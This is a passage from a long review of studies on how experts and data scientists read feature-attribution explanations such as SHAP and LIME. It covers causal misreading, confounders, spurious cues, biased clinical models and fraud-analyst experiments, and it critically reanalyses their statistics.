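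### Why a score reads like a cause

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, argue that the form of a feature attribution makes it easy to mistake for a causal claim about the world. An attribution presents a few features as reasons for an algorithm's output, in the form "because X = x, therefore Y = y", which people also use to explain real events. In their example, a chart shows that being over 56 contributed to a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. This means only that the age feature raised the algorithm's output, but a reader is likely to conclude that being over 56 keeps people out of work, which may or may not be true.

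People tend to explain events with a few strong causes, whereas an algorithm may combine dozens of weak ones. When the features on a chart match the causes a reader has in mind, the chart seems to confirm what she already believes.

To test this, Wan and colleagues ran a field experiment at a public employment agency in a European country from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors there rate each newly unemployed person's risk of being out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. An algorithm with 95 features gave a rating first, and the counsellor could keep or override it. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six features with the largest SHAP values for that rating, while those at three other centres saw no explanation. All then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5.

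The researchers inferred what counsellors thought caused unemployment, without asking them, from the seven features that best predicted the counsellors' final ratings. These included age, past long-term unemployment and receipt of a social integration subsidy. The researchers then compared cases in which SHAP's six features included at least four of those seven with cases in which they included few or none.

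SHAP made counsellors relatively more confident when its chart listed features they already relied on. The researchers measured how much more confident counsellors were in cases with high overlap than in cases with low overlap, then subtracted the gap at centres without SHAP from the gap at centres with it. The result was 0.284 points when they compared cases sharing at least four features with cases sharing none. It fell to 0.078 when the comparison group could share up to one feature, and to 0.028 when it could share up to two. Where the separate terms were significant, seeing SHAP with little or no overlap was associated with lower confidence.

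Wan and colleagues assigned SHAP to whole job centres but tested their results by shuffling individual cases. They report all three results as statistically significant on that test. A test that shuffled centres could never produce a one-sided p-value below 0.05, because there are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. They reply that a difference between centres could explain the results only if it grew with the overlap in the same way as the effect did. This is reasonable, but all three comparisons use the same six centres, and their comparison groups overlap.

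The seven features also may not represent the counsellors' beliefs about causes. They are the features that predicted the ratings, and the counsellors had seen the algorithm's rating before giving their own. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they measured the combined judgement of algorithm and human.

A confounder could enter through the subsidy, which strongly predicted a high rating. Wan and colleagues describe the supposed cause as either the subsidy or "personal circumstances associated with it". Poor health, for example, could qualify someone for the subsidy and also keep that person out of work. A chart with the subsidy at the top would then be faithful to the model, and a counsellor who had always regarded recipients as hard to place would feel confirmed. The experiment is evidence that experts gain confidence from agreement, but it didn't record whether any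 counsellor drew a causal conclusion, so it doesn't show that they accepted a confounded story.

This confidence is less justified than it may feel. A teacher who had taught the invented course for twenty years would have seen early watchers pass more often than late ones every year. Her belief and the model's score would come from the same misleading pattern, so their agreement would not be independent evidence. If she had also asked her students what they knew before the course, she might have found the confounder.

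### What readers add to a chart

Lay readers add information to explanations even when the model is simple and the explanation is exact. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79 percent of whom reported negligible or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. Each saw explanations of a model that predicted a patient's risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The models were a logistic regression and a small decision tree, both transparent enough that the researchers could guarantee faithful explanations.

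For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them. The feature-importance chart, for example, showed how much the model relied on each measurement overall, but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk. The correct answer was therefore "impossible to infer" for the statement that, according to the model, increasing someone's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes.

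Participants answered the settled question about feature importance correctly 68 percent of the time. The paper's regression coefficients imply that only about 20 percent correctly answered the open question, where the chart couldn't support a conclusion. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so most participants were drawing a conclusion rather than guessing. They were also more confident than those who recognised that the chart couldn't support one. Understanding the chart didn't clearly prevent this mistake, since people who answered more of the settled questions correctly did not do significantly better on the open ones.

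Participants made fewer mistakes of this kind with counterfactual explanations, and 39 percent answered the open question correctly. A sentence such as "had your glucose been 150, you would have been predicted with low risk" sounds like advice, but the question didn't test whether participants thought lowering someone's glucose would make them healthier. It was about whether the listed features were the most important ones, so the result doesn't show that counterfactuals are safer from causal misreading.

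Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study wrongly inferred the direction of a feature's effect within the model. This is one step short of inferring that the feature causes disease, and they were not asked about causes in the world. Many of them probably knew that a high BMI goes with diabetes and used that knowledge to fill in what the explanation left out. Experts have more such knowledge, but they may also be more aware of what an explanation leaves out. The study can't show which matters more, because all the participants were lay readers.

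Educators in the 2023 interviews by Swamy and colleagues had similar trouble with the lack of simple causal claims. The explanations could show, for example, that time spent on videos was important to the prediction for passing students, but not that spending more time contributed to success. The relationship could even have been negative. Knowing its direction would still not have shown whether time spent on videos affected students' success.

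Most of the educators went on to propose changes to the courses, and several of the proposals make sense only if the feature causes students to fail. Some suggested reminding students about deadlines, which would help if lateness makes students fail, but not in the invented course, where late watchers fail because they know less to begin with. Adding easier warm-up questions has the same weakness. Students who arrived with weak mathematics might be slow and fail for that reason, and a few warm-up questions might not be enough to help them.

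This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that experts accept a confounded story, but it falls short. The interviewers had asked the educators how they could act on the findings, and answering that requires assuming that changing some feature would change the outcome. Nobody knows whether a confounder affected the findings in these courses, so some of the proposals may also have been right.

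Many participants also asked about students' demographics or past knowledge. The models had learned from clicks on videos and quizzes, which reflect these only indirectly. The educators may not have suspected a confounder, since a teacher might want this information just to know her students better. But it was the right information to ask for, and the request suggests that some experts who were willing to propose changes also sensed that the charts left something out.

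### Catching the hidden cause

In the asthma case that Garreau and von Luxburg retell, a doctor's knowledge would help her catch the hidden cause. She would expect a lung disease to make pneumonia more dangerous, so the lower predicted risk for asthma patients would look wrong and give her a reason to ask for an explanation. She would also know that these patients are treated quickly, which explains the lower risk but was left out of the model's inputs.

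She might never have asked if the result hadn't surprised her. Suppose that quick treatment had been a little less effective, so that asthma slightly raised the predicted risk. The treatment would still have made asthma look less dangerous than it is without prompt care. But a higher risk would have matched medical knowledge, so a doctor would have had little reason to look further. The chart in the invented course is similarly plausible, because teachers would expect a good student to watch early.

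It is also hard to know how typical the asthma case is, because a confounder that nobody notices doesn't become a famous example. Researchers found other examples by studying the model itself. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip-fracture detection network that relied on which scanner had taken the image. If a hospital used one scanner mainly for emergencies, the type of scanner would predict fractures without causing them.

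Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a spurious cue to someone who doesn't already know about it. Their example is an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

To create flawed models, the researchers added a visual cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images for one category. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag "MGH" to images of children who had not reached puberty. They then took images that lacked the cue and that the model had assigned to other categories, added the cue, and counted how many the model reassigned to the altered category. They called a model spurious if it reassigned more than 85 percent and normal if it reassigned fewer than 10 percent for every cue.

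Attribution methods could highlight the tag when the researchers knew about it and gave the model images that contained it, but they also highlighted it when the model ignored it. The researchers scored each attribution map on its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dog photographs, the plain gradient method scored 0.71 with the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 with the model that did not. A person who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which model she was looking at. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

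To test whether explanations reveal an unknown cue, the researchers used ordinary images without the tag and compared the maps from spurious and normal models. They reasoned that very similar maps would give a practitioner no cause for concern. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity was only between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak by their own rule of thumb. Because the maps differed, the claim that explanations give no sign of an unknown cue is less secure. The difference still doesn't make the methods reliable in practice, because a practitioner usually has one model and no sound version of it for comparison.

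*Explainer Divergence Scores*, also from 2022, takes the opposite position in its subtitle, *Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations*. It scores how well explainers detect such cues. An explainer could score well and still leave the cue too faint for a person to notice.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half the groups were explicitly warned about possible spurious cues. The explanations tested were SmoothGrad, which highlights parts of the image; TCAV, which measures how sensitive a category is to a concept the user chooses; and a list of the training images that most influenced the prediction. A control group saw only predictions.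 The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

As Adebayo and colleagues stress, no group clearly rejected the spurious model without a warning, and only the TCAV group did with one. But people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV without a warning still rated the spurious model one step below the normal one, while people without explanations rated the two the same. The explanations seem to have made some participants uneasy without giving them enough reason to reject the model.

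Whether a participant could have noticed the tag depends on the type of explanation. SmoothGrad can reveal a tag only if the image contains one. TCAV can reveal it only if somebody has thought to test for tags. Influential training images help only if the user starts from an image with the tag and then sees that the training images have it too. The warning matters because of these limits. The ease with which students spotted snow behind the wolves in Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 experiment may also be misleading, because snow is large, visible and familiar.

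As far as the paper reports, these participants were not experts on dogs, and a hospital tag is easier to find than a confounder because the tag is in the image. An attribution can score only a model's inputs. When the model's only inputs were watching times, participants could not have found prior knowledge in the chart, however carefully they studied it. Readers have to think of such a confounder themselves, and a domain expert should have an advantage in doing so.

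### Clinicians and biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a survey of practising clinicians in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. According to *The Hospitalist*, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, who answered between April 2022 and January 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

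The clinicians read nine short descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the likely cause. Two descriptions came without AI input to establish the clinicians' baseline accuracy (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Six others came with a prediction from either a standard model or one that the researchers had made systematically biased.

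*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) found that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percent over the baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions and explanations. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percent when they saw the biased model's predictions, and adding explanations did not reduce the harm.

The clinicians could have caught the errors without the explanations, by noticing that a prediction didn't fit the symptoms in the patient's description. Whether an explanation could help further depends on the bias. Suppose a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in older people, and its explanation highlights part of a chest X-ray. The highlighted area may look odd, but nothing in it indicates age. A clinician, who sees patients one at a time, would have to compare many of them to notice the pattern.

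This is good evidence that a biased model can sway clinicians even when they have explanations, but it does not show that they accept confounded stories. The survey measured diagnoses, and a clinician could follow a bad prediction without believing anything about why the model made it. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour called for better tools to communicate why a model makes its decisions. Such tools might expose this kind of bias, but they would not help the teacher in the invented course, who already has a correct explanation of the model's predictions.

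Another kind of test gives clinicians false explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the features and their contributions in the explanations for recommended insulin doses in ten cases. They then showed clinicians the doses and explanations without saying that the explanations were faulty. Experts had already reviewed the shuffled items to make sure that none matched a plausible but rare clinical situation.

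That review improves the test, because nobody can argue that a shuffled explanation is unusual but true. It also limits the test to explanations that a knowledgeable reader has good reason to reject. A confounded explanation is harder to reject because it is both plausible and faithful to the model. In a similar test for teachers, the same kind of review would remove the early-watching chart, since any experienced teacher would find it plausible.

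## Does machine-learning training make people better judges of explanations?

A teacher finds the chart about early watching plausible partly because she knows how good students behave. A data scientist who has never taught has fewer expectations that the chart could confirm. He also knows how to check it, for example by going back to the raw data or retraining the model without the feature. We might therefore expect data scientists to judge explanations better than teachers or doctors do.

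The evidence that machine-learning training makes people better judges of explanations is weak. More experienced data scientists seem somewhat more cautious, and they check more. But many people with machine-learning training accept charts they can't interpret, and even skilled ones often misjudge whether a strange result comes from the data, the model or the explainer.

The main studies of this question covered topics such as income, reoffending and the sinking of the Titanic. The researchers recruited participants for their knowledge of machine learning, not for expertise in these topics, though everyone has everyday opinions about them. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who know both machine learning and the field.

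### Faults that the charts made visible

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, asked six data scientists at a large technology company which problems they often met at work. They then planted such problems in a public dataset of American census records from 1994 and trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000. The researchers watched eleven data scientists explore the data and a model. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Readers can look at these curves directly, so they need no post-hoc explainer. All eleven participants had a printed tutorial.

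For one of the planted faults, the researchers replaced the real age of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 people has 2,500 high earners, and 250 people are really 38, 80 of them high earners. Changing the age of 250 high earners to 38 roughly doubles the number of recorded 38-year-olds and raises the share of them who are high earners from about a third to about two-thirds. The model learns this pattern, so a faithful chart of the effect of age has a spike at 38.

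| Planted problem | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
| --- | --- |
| Ages of some high earners replaced with 38 | 4 |
| The same kind of employer entered under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data applied to the present | 10 |
| Too few misclassified cases to suggest improvements | 8 |

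The high count for the 1994 data is less impressive because the researchers asked directly whether the model would work on current data. Participants noticed the first four problems, which were in the features themselves, 11 times out of a possible 44. The researchers also marked generously, counting any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing as noticing a problem. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

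Some participants noticed the fault and explained it away. One GAM user noticed the spike at 38 and wasn't sure what caused it, but concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Others relied on the tool's reputation. A SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another, who admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values, assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason. But two participants largely stopped using the tools because the explanations were less clear than they had expected.

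### A scrambled explanation

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with at least some machine-learning experience. The survey used the same data, models and tools, but for about half the participants, the researchers had rearranged the feature names in the charts so that the features with the smallest contributions appeared to be the most important, and vice versa. This distorted the explanations more thoroughly than the decoy that educators saw, which only reversed directions.

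People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, by a margin far too large to be chance, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. They seem to have believed the chart and blamed the model, as the doctors in Han and colleagues' study did when a heat map highlighted the wrong part of a lung. In the survey, blaming the model was a mistake, because the model was the same whichever charts people saw.

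Despite participants' doubts, the scrambled charts made no measurable difference to how ready they rated the model for deployment. Only 18.3 percent of all participants gave a low rating and 14.2 percent a neutral one, so about two-thirds thought the model was ready. Many of them relied on intuition from past projects. One wrote that the performance figures seemed good and that they would deploy the model and see whether it worked. The researchers probably computed those figures on the altered data, in which case the figures could not have exposed the planted faults.

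Several participants made up a story to fit the chart. One person who saw a scrambled SHAP chart wrote that a college education, a full-time job in the private sector, marriage and being white indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". The story is plausible, but the chart had put the least important features at the top. Another, in the group with genuine charts, thought the model was right to give widowed people a higher chance of a high income because they are more likely to inherit. Everyday knowledge, without any training in economics, was enough to make the charts seem plausible, and knowledge of machine learning didn't stop people from using it that way.

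Few participants could have caught the problem by reading the charts more closely, because few knew what the numbers meant. Kaur and colleagues asked them to describe what each chart's axes showed. Only 5.6 percent accurately described the score axis for charts of a single prediction, and 1.9 percent did for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half didn't understand the axis at all, often thinking it showed the model's predictions or the true labels. GAM users answered the factual questions more accurately than SHAP users and reported less mental effort, so some of the difficulty came from the tool.

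People with more experience tended to be slightly less confident in the explanations and in the model. The paper describes experience as "strongly negatively correlated" with both, but the correlations are only −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounts for about 3 and 7 percent of the variation in the ratings. With 197 people, a correlation of −0.17 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.02, not below 0.01 as printed. The researchers also hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

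In a separate regression, experience has a coefficient of −0.02 on the deployment rating, but the paper doesn't state the unit of experience. If it is months, someone with four more years of experience would rate the model's readiness about one point lower out of seven, a meaningful difference. If it is years, the effect is negligible.

Participants varied a good deal. One with two months of experience worried about the spike for people in their late thirties, pointing out that they would soon be older. Another, with four years of experience, looked at scrambled GAM charts and saw no red flags.

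### Choosing an explainer by its name

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for a study of disagreement between explainers, first posted in 2022 and published in a journal in 2024. Twenty-two of them said they almost always use several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explainers disagree. Twenty-one counted it as disagreement when explainers chose different top features, 19 when they gave a feature different signs, and 18 when they ranked features in a different order. Sixteen also compared particular pairs of features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score for a loan.

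One interviewee said that a predicted loan refusal could be trusted if the explanation showed a past bankruptcy contributing to the refusal, but not if it showed the bankruptcy counting towards approval. This judgement of plausibility relies on some knowledge of lending, and a loan officer would probably have said the same.

To measure how often explainers disagree, Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into scores. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of top $k$ features from two explainers, feature agreement is

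$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{k}$$

and stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both. They applied the scores to six explainers on four datasets. One came from COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, and had only seven features. With $k=5$, the explainers agreed better on which features were at the top than on their order and signs. But any two sets of five features drawn from seven share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random sets would average 0.71. A moderately high score there means little.

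Ranking all seven features avoids this problem. For ten of the fifteen pairs of explainers, the two rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features near the top of one tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was usually worse on a credit dataset with 20 features, and worse still on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words.

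On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked segments almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), but the single-pixel scores from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were uncorrelated. How much explanation methods disagree therefore depends partly on how finely the input is divided.

Another 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, then looked at pairs of conflicting explanations for a neural network trained on the COMPAS data. Each person saw five pairs, labeled with the names of the explanation methods, and could follow links to the original papers. They said which explanation they would rely on if the two disagreed, or could answer "it depends."

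Opinions on a given pair varied, but there was a clear favourite overall. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of the disagreements it was part of, and Gradient×Input, which multiplies the model's slope by the feature's value, in 7 percent. Their reasons fell mainly into three groups:

- In 33 percent of cases, the method was better in itself, because of its theory, its stability or how recently it had come out.
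- In 32 percent, the explanation fitted the participant's intuition, for example because it treated prior offences as important.
- In 23 percent, the participant believed that LIME and SHAP suit tables of data.

If these groups don't overlap, more than half the reasons were unrelated to the explanation shown. This may be why the data scientists had a favourite, while the educators in Swamy and colleagues' interviews, who didn't see the explainers' names, changed their preference from one course to the next. Nobody has shown data scientists the same charts without names, which would be a simple way to test how much the names matter.

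A method's reputation has some value as evidence. KernelSHAP could at least calculate Shapley values exactly here, because seven features have only 128 combinations. But the rule that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data is a poor guide to faithfulness, since gradient methods did better on the life-expectancy data in one of Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju's tests.

Krishna and colleagues also asked what participants do at work, and report that 86 percent of those in this second study either used ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve disagreements. That figure is actually 12 of the 14 people who said they met disagreements in practice. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as which software was easier to use or better documented, and five had no method. The other two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation is. This is the most principled answer, but it requires choosing a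 metric, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that so many exist that a user may still be unclear about how to proceed.

### Novices who read more closely

These participants all had some training. To see what greater skill adds, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists in *From Curiosity to Caution*. Each thought aloud while working through a notebook that contained a model predicting who survived the Titanic, SHAP charts and a tutorial. They then used SHAP or any other method they liked to answer ten multiple-choice questions that tested how well they could reason with the model's output.

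The novices built their understanding around SHAP. They moved quickly from the data to the charts, returned to the same charts several times, and came up with stories to explain them. One said it was "kind of obvious" that passengers with the most expensive tickets survived more often, since they were probably in safer parts of the ship with more lifeboats.

The experts began by considering the purpose of the data and their own hypotheses. They read one chart of each kind, skimmed the rest and used SHAP mainly to check what they already suspected. Many wrote their own code instead. They preferred denser displays, such as tables of counterfactuals, because they wanted to draw their own conclusions. Novices, by contrast, liked the simple bar charts that most clinicians favour.

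Yet novices answered 80.9 percent of the questions correctly and experts 74.2 percent. Naqvi and colleagues attribute this gap to working style more than ability. Novices had inspected every chart and remembered the details, while experts had skimmed. Consistent with this, novices spent 12.1 percent of the session on the SHAP tutorial and experts 8.7 percent, a difference of about two minutes in an average session of 68 minutes.

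The gap in scores amounts to two-thirds of one question and may be due to chance. Individual scores varied by about 17 points around each group's average, and a t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.35, so the experts weren't clearly better or worse than the novices. It is still surprising that they didn't do better, but marks depended mostly on reading the explanations, and an expert who decides that a chart isn't worth much attention will lose marks. Despite their caution about SHAP, experts were about as confident in their own answers as novices were (6.1 and 5.95 out of 7).

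Everyone in Naqvi and colleagues' study was between 21 and 30, and 21 of the 23 had a master's degree or a doctorate. The researchers divided them into experts and novices by their scores on an AI literacy test, and set the threshold at 67 percent partly because it produced groups of similar size. The groups were not far apart, as experts rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 5.4 on a seven-point scale and novices rated theirs at 4.5.

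The test is also unreliable. In the first round of recruitment, about 400 people scored highly, but in interviews most of them knew less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI during the sessions. The researchers discarded that round, recruited through trusted networks and used interviews to confirm each person's level. The results still come from only 23 people and one explainer, with one session per person, so they can't show how someone with twenty years of experience would behave.

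*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) also found novices more positive than experts about explanations. Ten novices and ten experts in machine learning used DashAI, a program for building models without writing code, to produce and interpret three kinds of explanation, including KernelSHAP. At least 80 percent of participants completed each task. Novices mostly agreed or strongly agreed that the explanations were useful, accurate and trustworthy, while experts more often wanted further detail. The difference in overall satisfaction could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

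Novices also reported more trust in the system, but the evidence for this is weaker. Answers to the trust questionnaire were not very consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.60, where 0.70 is the usual minimum), and Abarca and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. Part of the questionnaire measured people's general tendency to trust automation, which may have been higher in novices before the study began. Abarca and colleagues also conclude that explanations improved confidence in the system, but they describe no group without explanations and no measurement beforehand. None of the tasks tested whether novices were right to rate the explanations as accurate.

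In all three comparisons by skill, people who knew more were more cautious. But nobody assigned people to be trained or untrained, so cautious people may be more likely to become experts. Caution is also useful only if people are cautious about the right things.

### Finding where the fault lies

The experts in Naqvi and colleagues' study noticed that some SHAP charts reflected overfitting to a few unusual passengers. A faithful explanation should reveal such overfitting, which is a reason to distrust the model, but several experts took it as a reason to distrust SHAP. Only two of the 12 separated the explainer from the problems in the data and the model, and saw that the charts had helped to reveal those problems. The survey participants in 2020 made the opposite mistake when a false chart led them to doubt the model.

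Not knowing how the explainer works makes this confusion more likely. One expert who had read the tutorial still couldn't tell whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope. It isn't, and an analyst who thinks it might be will find some accurate charts odd. Novices could make simpler mistakes. One misremembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, and then judged that a single prediction fitted this pattern. Another novice correctly read that women were more likely to survive.

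Training does teach people to test an explanation against something else, a habit that most doctors and teachers lack. The test helps only if it would reveal the fault. One of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed statistically compared average ages, found that the result agreed with SHAP, and said "All's good!" with a confidence of 7 out of 7. The comparison used the same altered ages that the model had learned from, so agreement was to be expected. Six years later, an expert working on the Titanic data said that instead of looking at SHAP values, "I would just plot the age distribution". That plot would probably have exposed the fault in Kaur and colleagues' census data, because it would have shown far too many people aged exactly 38.

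Neither check would reveal the role of prior knowledge in the invented course, because the data doesn't include prior knowledge. A data scientist could easily test for its effect, but only after someone who knows the students suggested recording it.

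## Does the trust that experts report match what they do?

A paper that introduces a medical AI system may offer a small survey of doctors as evidence that people will trust the system. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects irregular heartbeats in readings from a wearable monitor. The system uses SHAP to score the features behind each prediction and a language model to turn the scores into a written report. Of the 12 practising cardiologists who rated the reports, 11 agreed that the reports increased their trust in the system.

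Reported trust of this kind is a poor guide to whether explanations improve experts' decisions. When researchers recorded fraud analysts' decisions and confidence, explanations raised the analysts' confidence without measurably improving their decisions. Heatmaps did help radiologists and factory workers make better decisions, but a trust survey could not have shown that improvement.

### What a trust survey leaves out

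The survey of cardiologists was small, but a bigger problem is that all twelve saw the same reports, so there is nothing to compare their answers with. Their trust may have risen because the reports were faithful, because the reports agreed with what cardiologists already know about heartbeats, or because the language model writes well. Some may simply have been polite. Khalid and colleagues write that the explanations "significantly enhance diagnostic confidence", but in one of their tables they more accurately describe the survey as formative feedback, which usually means comments for improving a design.

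Good writing is a serious possibility. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time, among the general public and medical students. People reported more trust in Occlusion-1 and a better understanding of it. Once the researchers controlled for format, however, the only remaining lead was that of Occlusion-1 in words over SHAP as a chart, so people probably liked the text more than the method. (The cardiologists whom Haas and colleagues interviewed mostly preferred the chart.)

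A better study would randomly assign some cardiologists to see the predictions without the reports. If their trust were just as high, the reports would have added nothing to it. The study would also include false reports, such as ones with the SHAP scores shuffled among the features, to test whether trust depends on what a report contains. In Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app, empty explanations earned nearly as much trust as full ones. Without the empty ones for comparison, the full explanations would have seemed to succeed. Finally, the study would include heartbeats that the model gets wrong and record each cardiologist's diagnosis.

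With those diagnoses, researchers could calculate how well people tell good advice from bad:

$$D = P(\text{agree with AI}\mid\text{AI right}) - P(\text{agree with AI}\mid\text{AI wrong})$$

Suppose that doctors without explanations agree with an AI 80 percent of the time when it is right and 40 percent of the time when it is wrong, and that explanations raise both figures by ten points. The doctors now rely on the AI more, and might well report more trust, but $D$ is still 40 points. If the explanations had instead raised agreement to 90 percent when the AI is right and lowered it to 30 percent when it is wrong, $D$ would have grown to 60 points.

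### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Two experiments at an online retailer show how much experimental design matters. The retailer's model gives each order a risk score, approves the safest orders, rejects the riskiest and leaves those in between to human analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional analysts judge these in-between orders from the order details alone, then with the model's score, and then with the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six features with the largest scores from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (an explainer for models built from decision trees). All three explainers used the same layout, so a preference for charts or text couldn't affect the comparison.

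In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and explainers but made it more like the analysts' real work. Fraud made up 15 percent of the orders, as in practice, down from 50 percent in the earlier experiment. Analysts could also pass an order to a senior colleague. The researchers used 500 orders per condition, up from 200 or 300, and added two kinds of worthless explanation. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

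| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Sure of decision, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% | 12% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% | 24% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% | 27% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% | 33% |
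| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% | 36% |
| Details, score and random features | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% | – |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% | – |

In 2022, none of the explainers significantly improved decisions over the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts about 15 seconds slower per order. Yet the analysts felt more confident with the explainers. With LIME, they were sure of 36 percent of their decisions, up from 24 percent with the score alone. The retailer would also have lost the most revenue with LIME, though that difference could be due to chance. The analysts didn't pass fewer orders to a senior colleague, as would be expected if they really felt less doubt. They passed on 2.2 percent with the score alone and between 2.6 and 3.2 percent with the three explainers, which is not a significant change.

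The analysts did notice the worthless explanations. They rated the information much lower than when they had only the order details, even though they still had those details and now had the score too. Their confidence fell back to about where it was with the score alone, but their decisions were about as good as with the real explainers. An explanation that cites the end of an IP address is much easier to spot than the decoy that many educators chose.

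The analysts always worked through the conditions in the same order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the worthless explanations last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts gradually learned to ignore explanations, which might be why SHAP slowed them down the most. Practice alone can't explain the rise in confidence, because confidence fell again in the last conditions.

The analysts' opinions of the explainers also changed between the experiments. In 2021 they liked LIME least, probably because its explanations were repetitive, with one feature appearing in 89.7 percent of them. In 2022 they said they were most confident with LIME and got the best information from it. The two experiments asked different questions, but a retailer that relied on these analysts' opinions to choose an explainer could have rejected LIME in 2021 and chosen it in 2022.

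### Why the fraud experiments differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of Jesus and colleagues in 2021, and write that the earlier paper attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations. But Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The largest gain, SHAP's 8.7 points, has a p-value of about 0.056 on a simple test that treats each order as independent and does not correct for testing three explainers. The two experiments are therefore compatible on whether explanations improve on the score.

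They conflict over the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by nearly 6 in 2022. The different share of fraud is the obvious suspect. If a fraction $r$ of the orders is fraudulent,

$$\text{accuracy} = r\times\text{share of frauds caught} + (1-r)\times\text{share of good orders approved}$$

At $r = 0.15$, the 2021 catch and approval rates give accuracies of 77.0 percent with the order details alone, 72.1 percent with the score, and 78.1 to 80.5 percent with the explainers. This reverses a main finding from 2021, that analysts were most accurate with the details alone. But the score still lowers accuracy, so the mix of orders can't be the only reason for the conflict.

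The mix of fraudulent and legitimate orders may also have changed how the analysts behaved. People used to seeing 15 percent fraud will approve most orders, and in 2021 the analysts approved about 77 percent when they saw the score, although half of all the orders were fraudulent. The smaller samples and the lack of a third option may have mattered too. Nobody has varied these design choices one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

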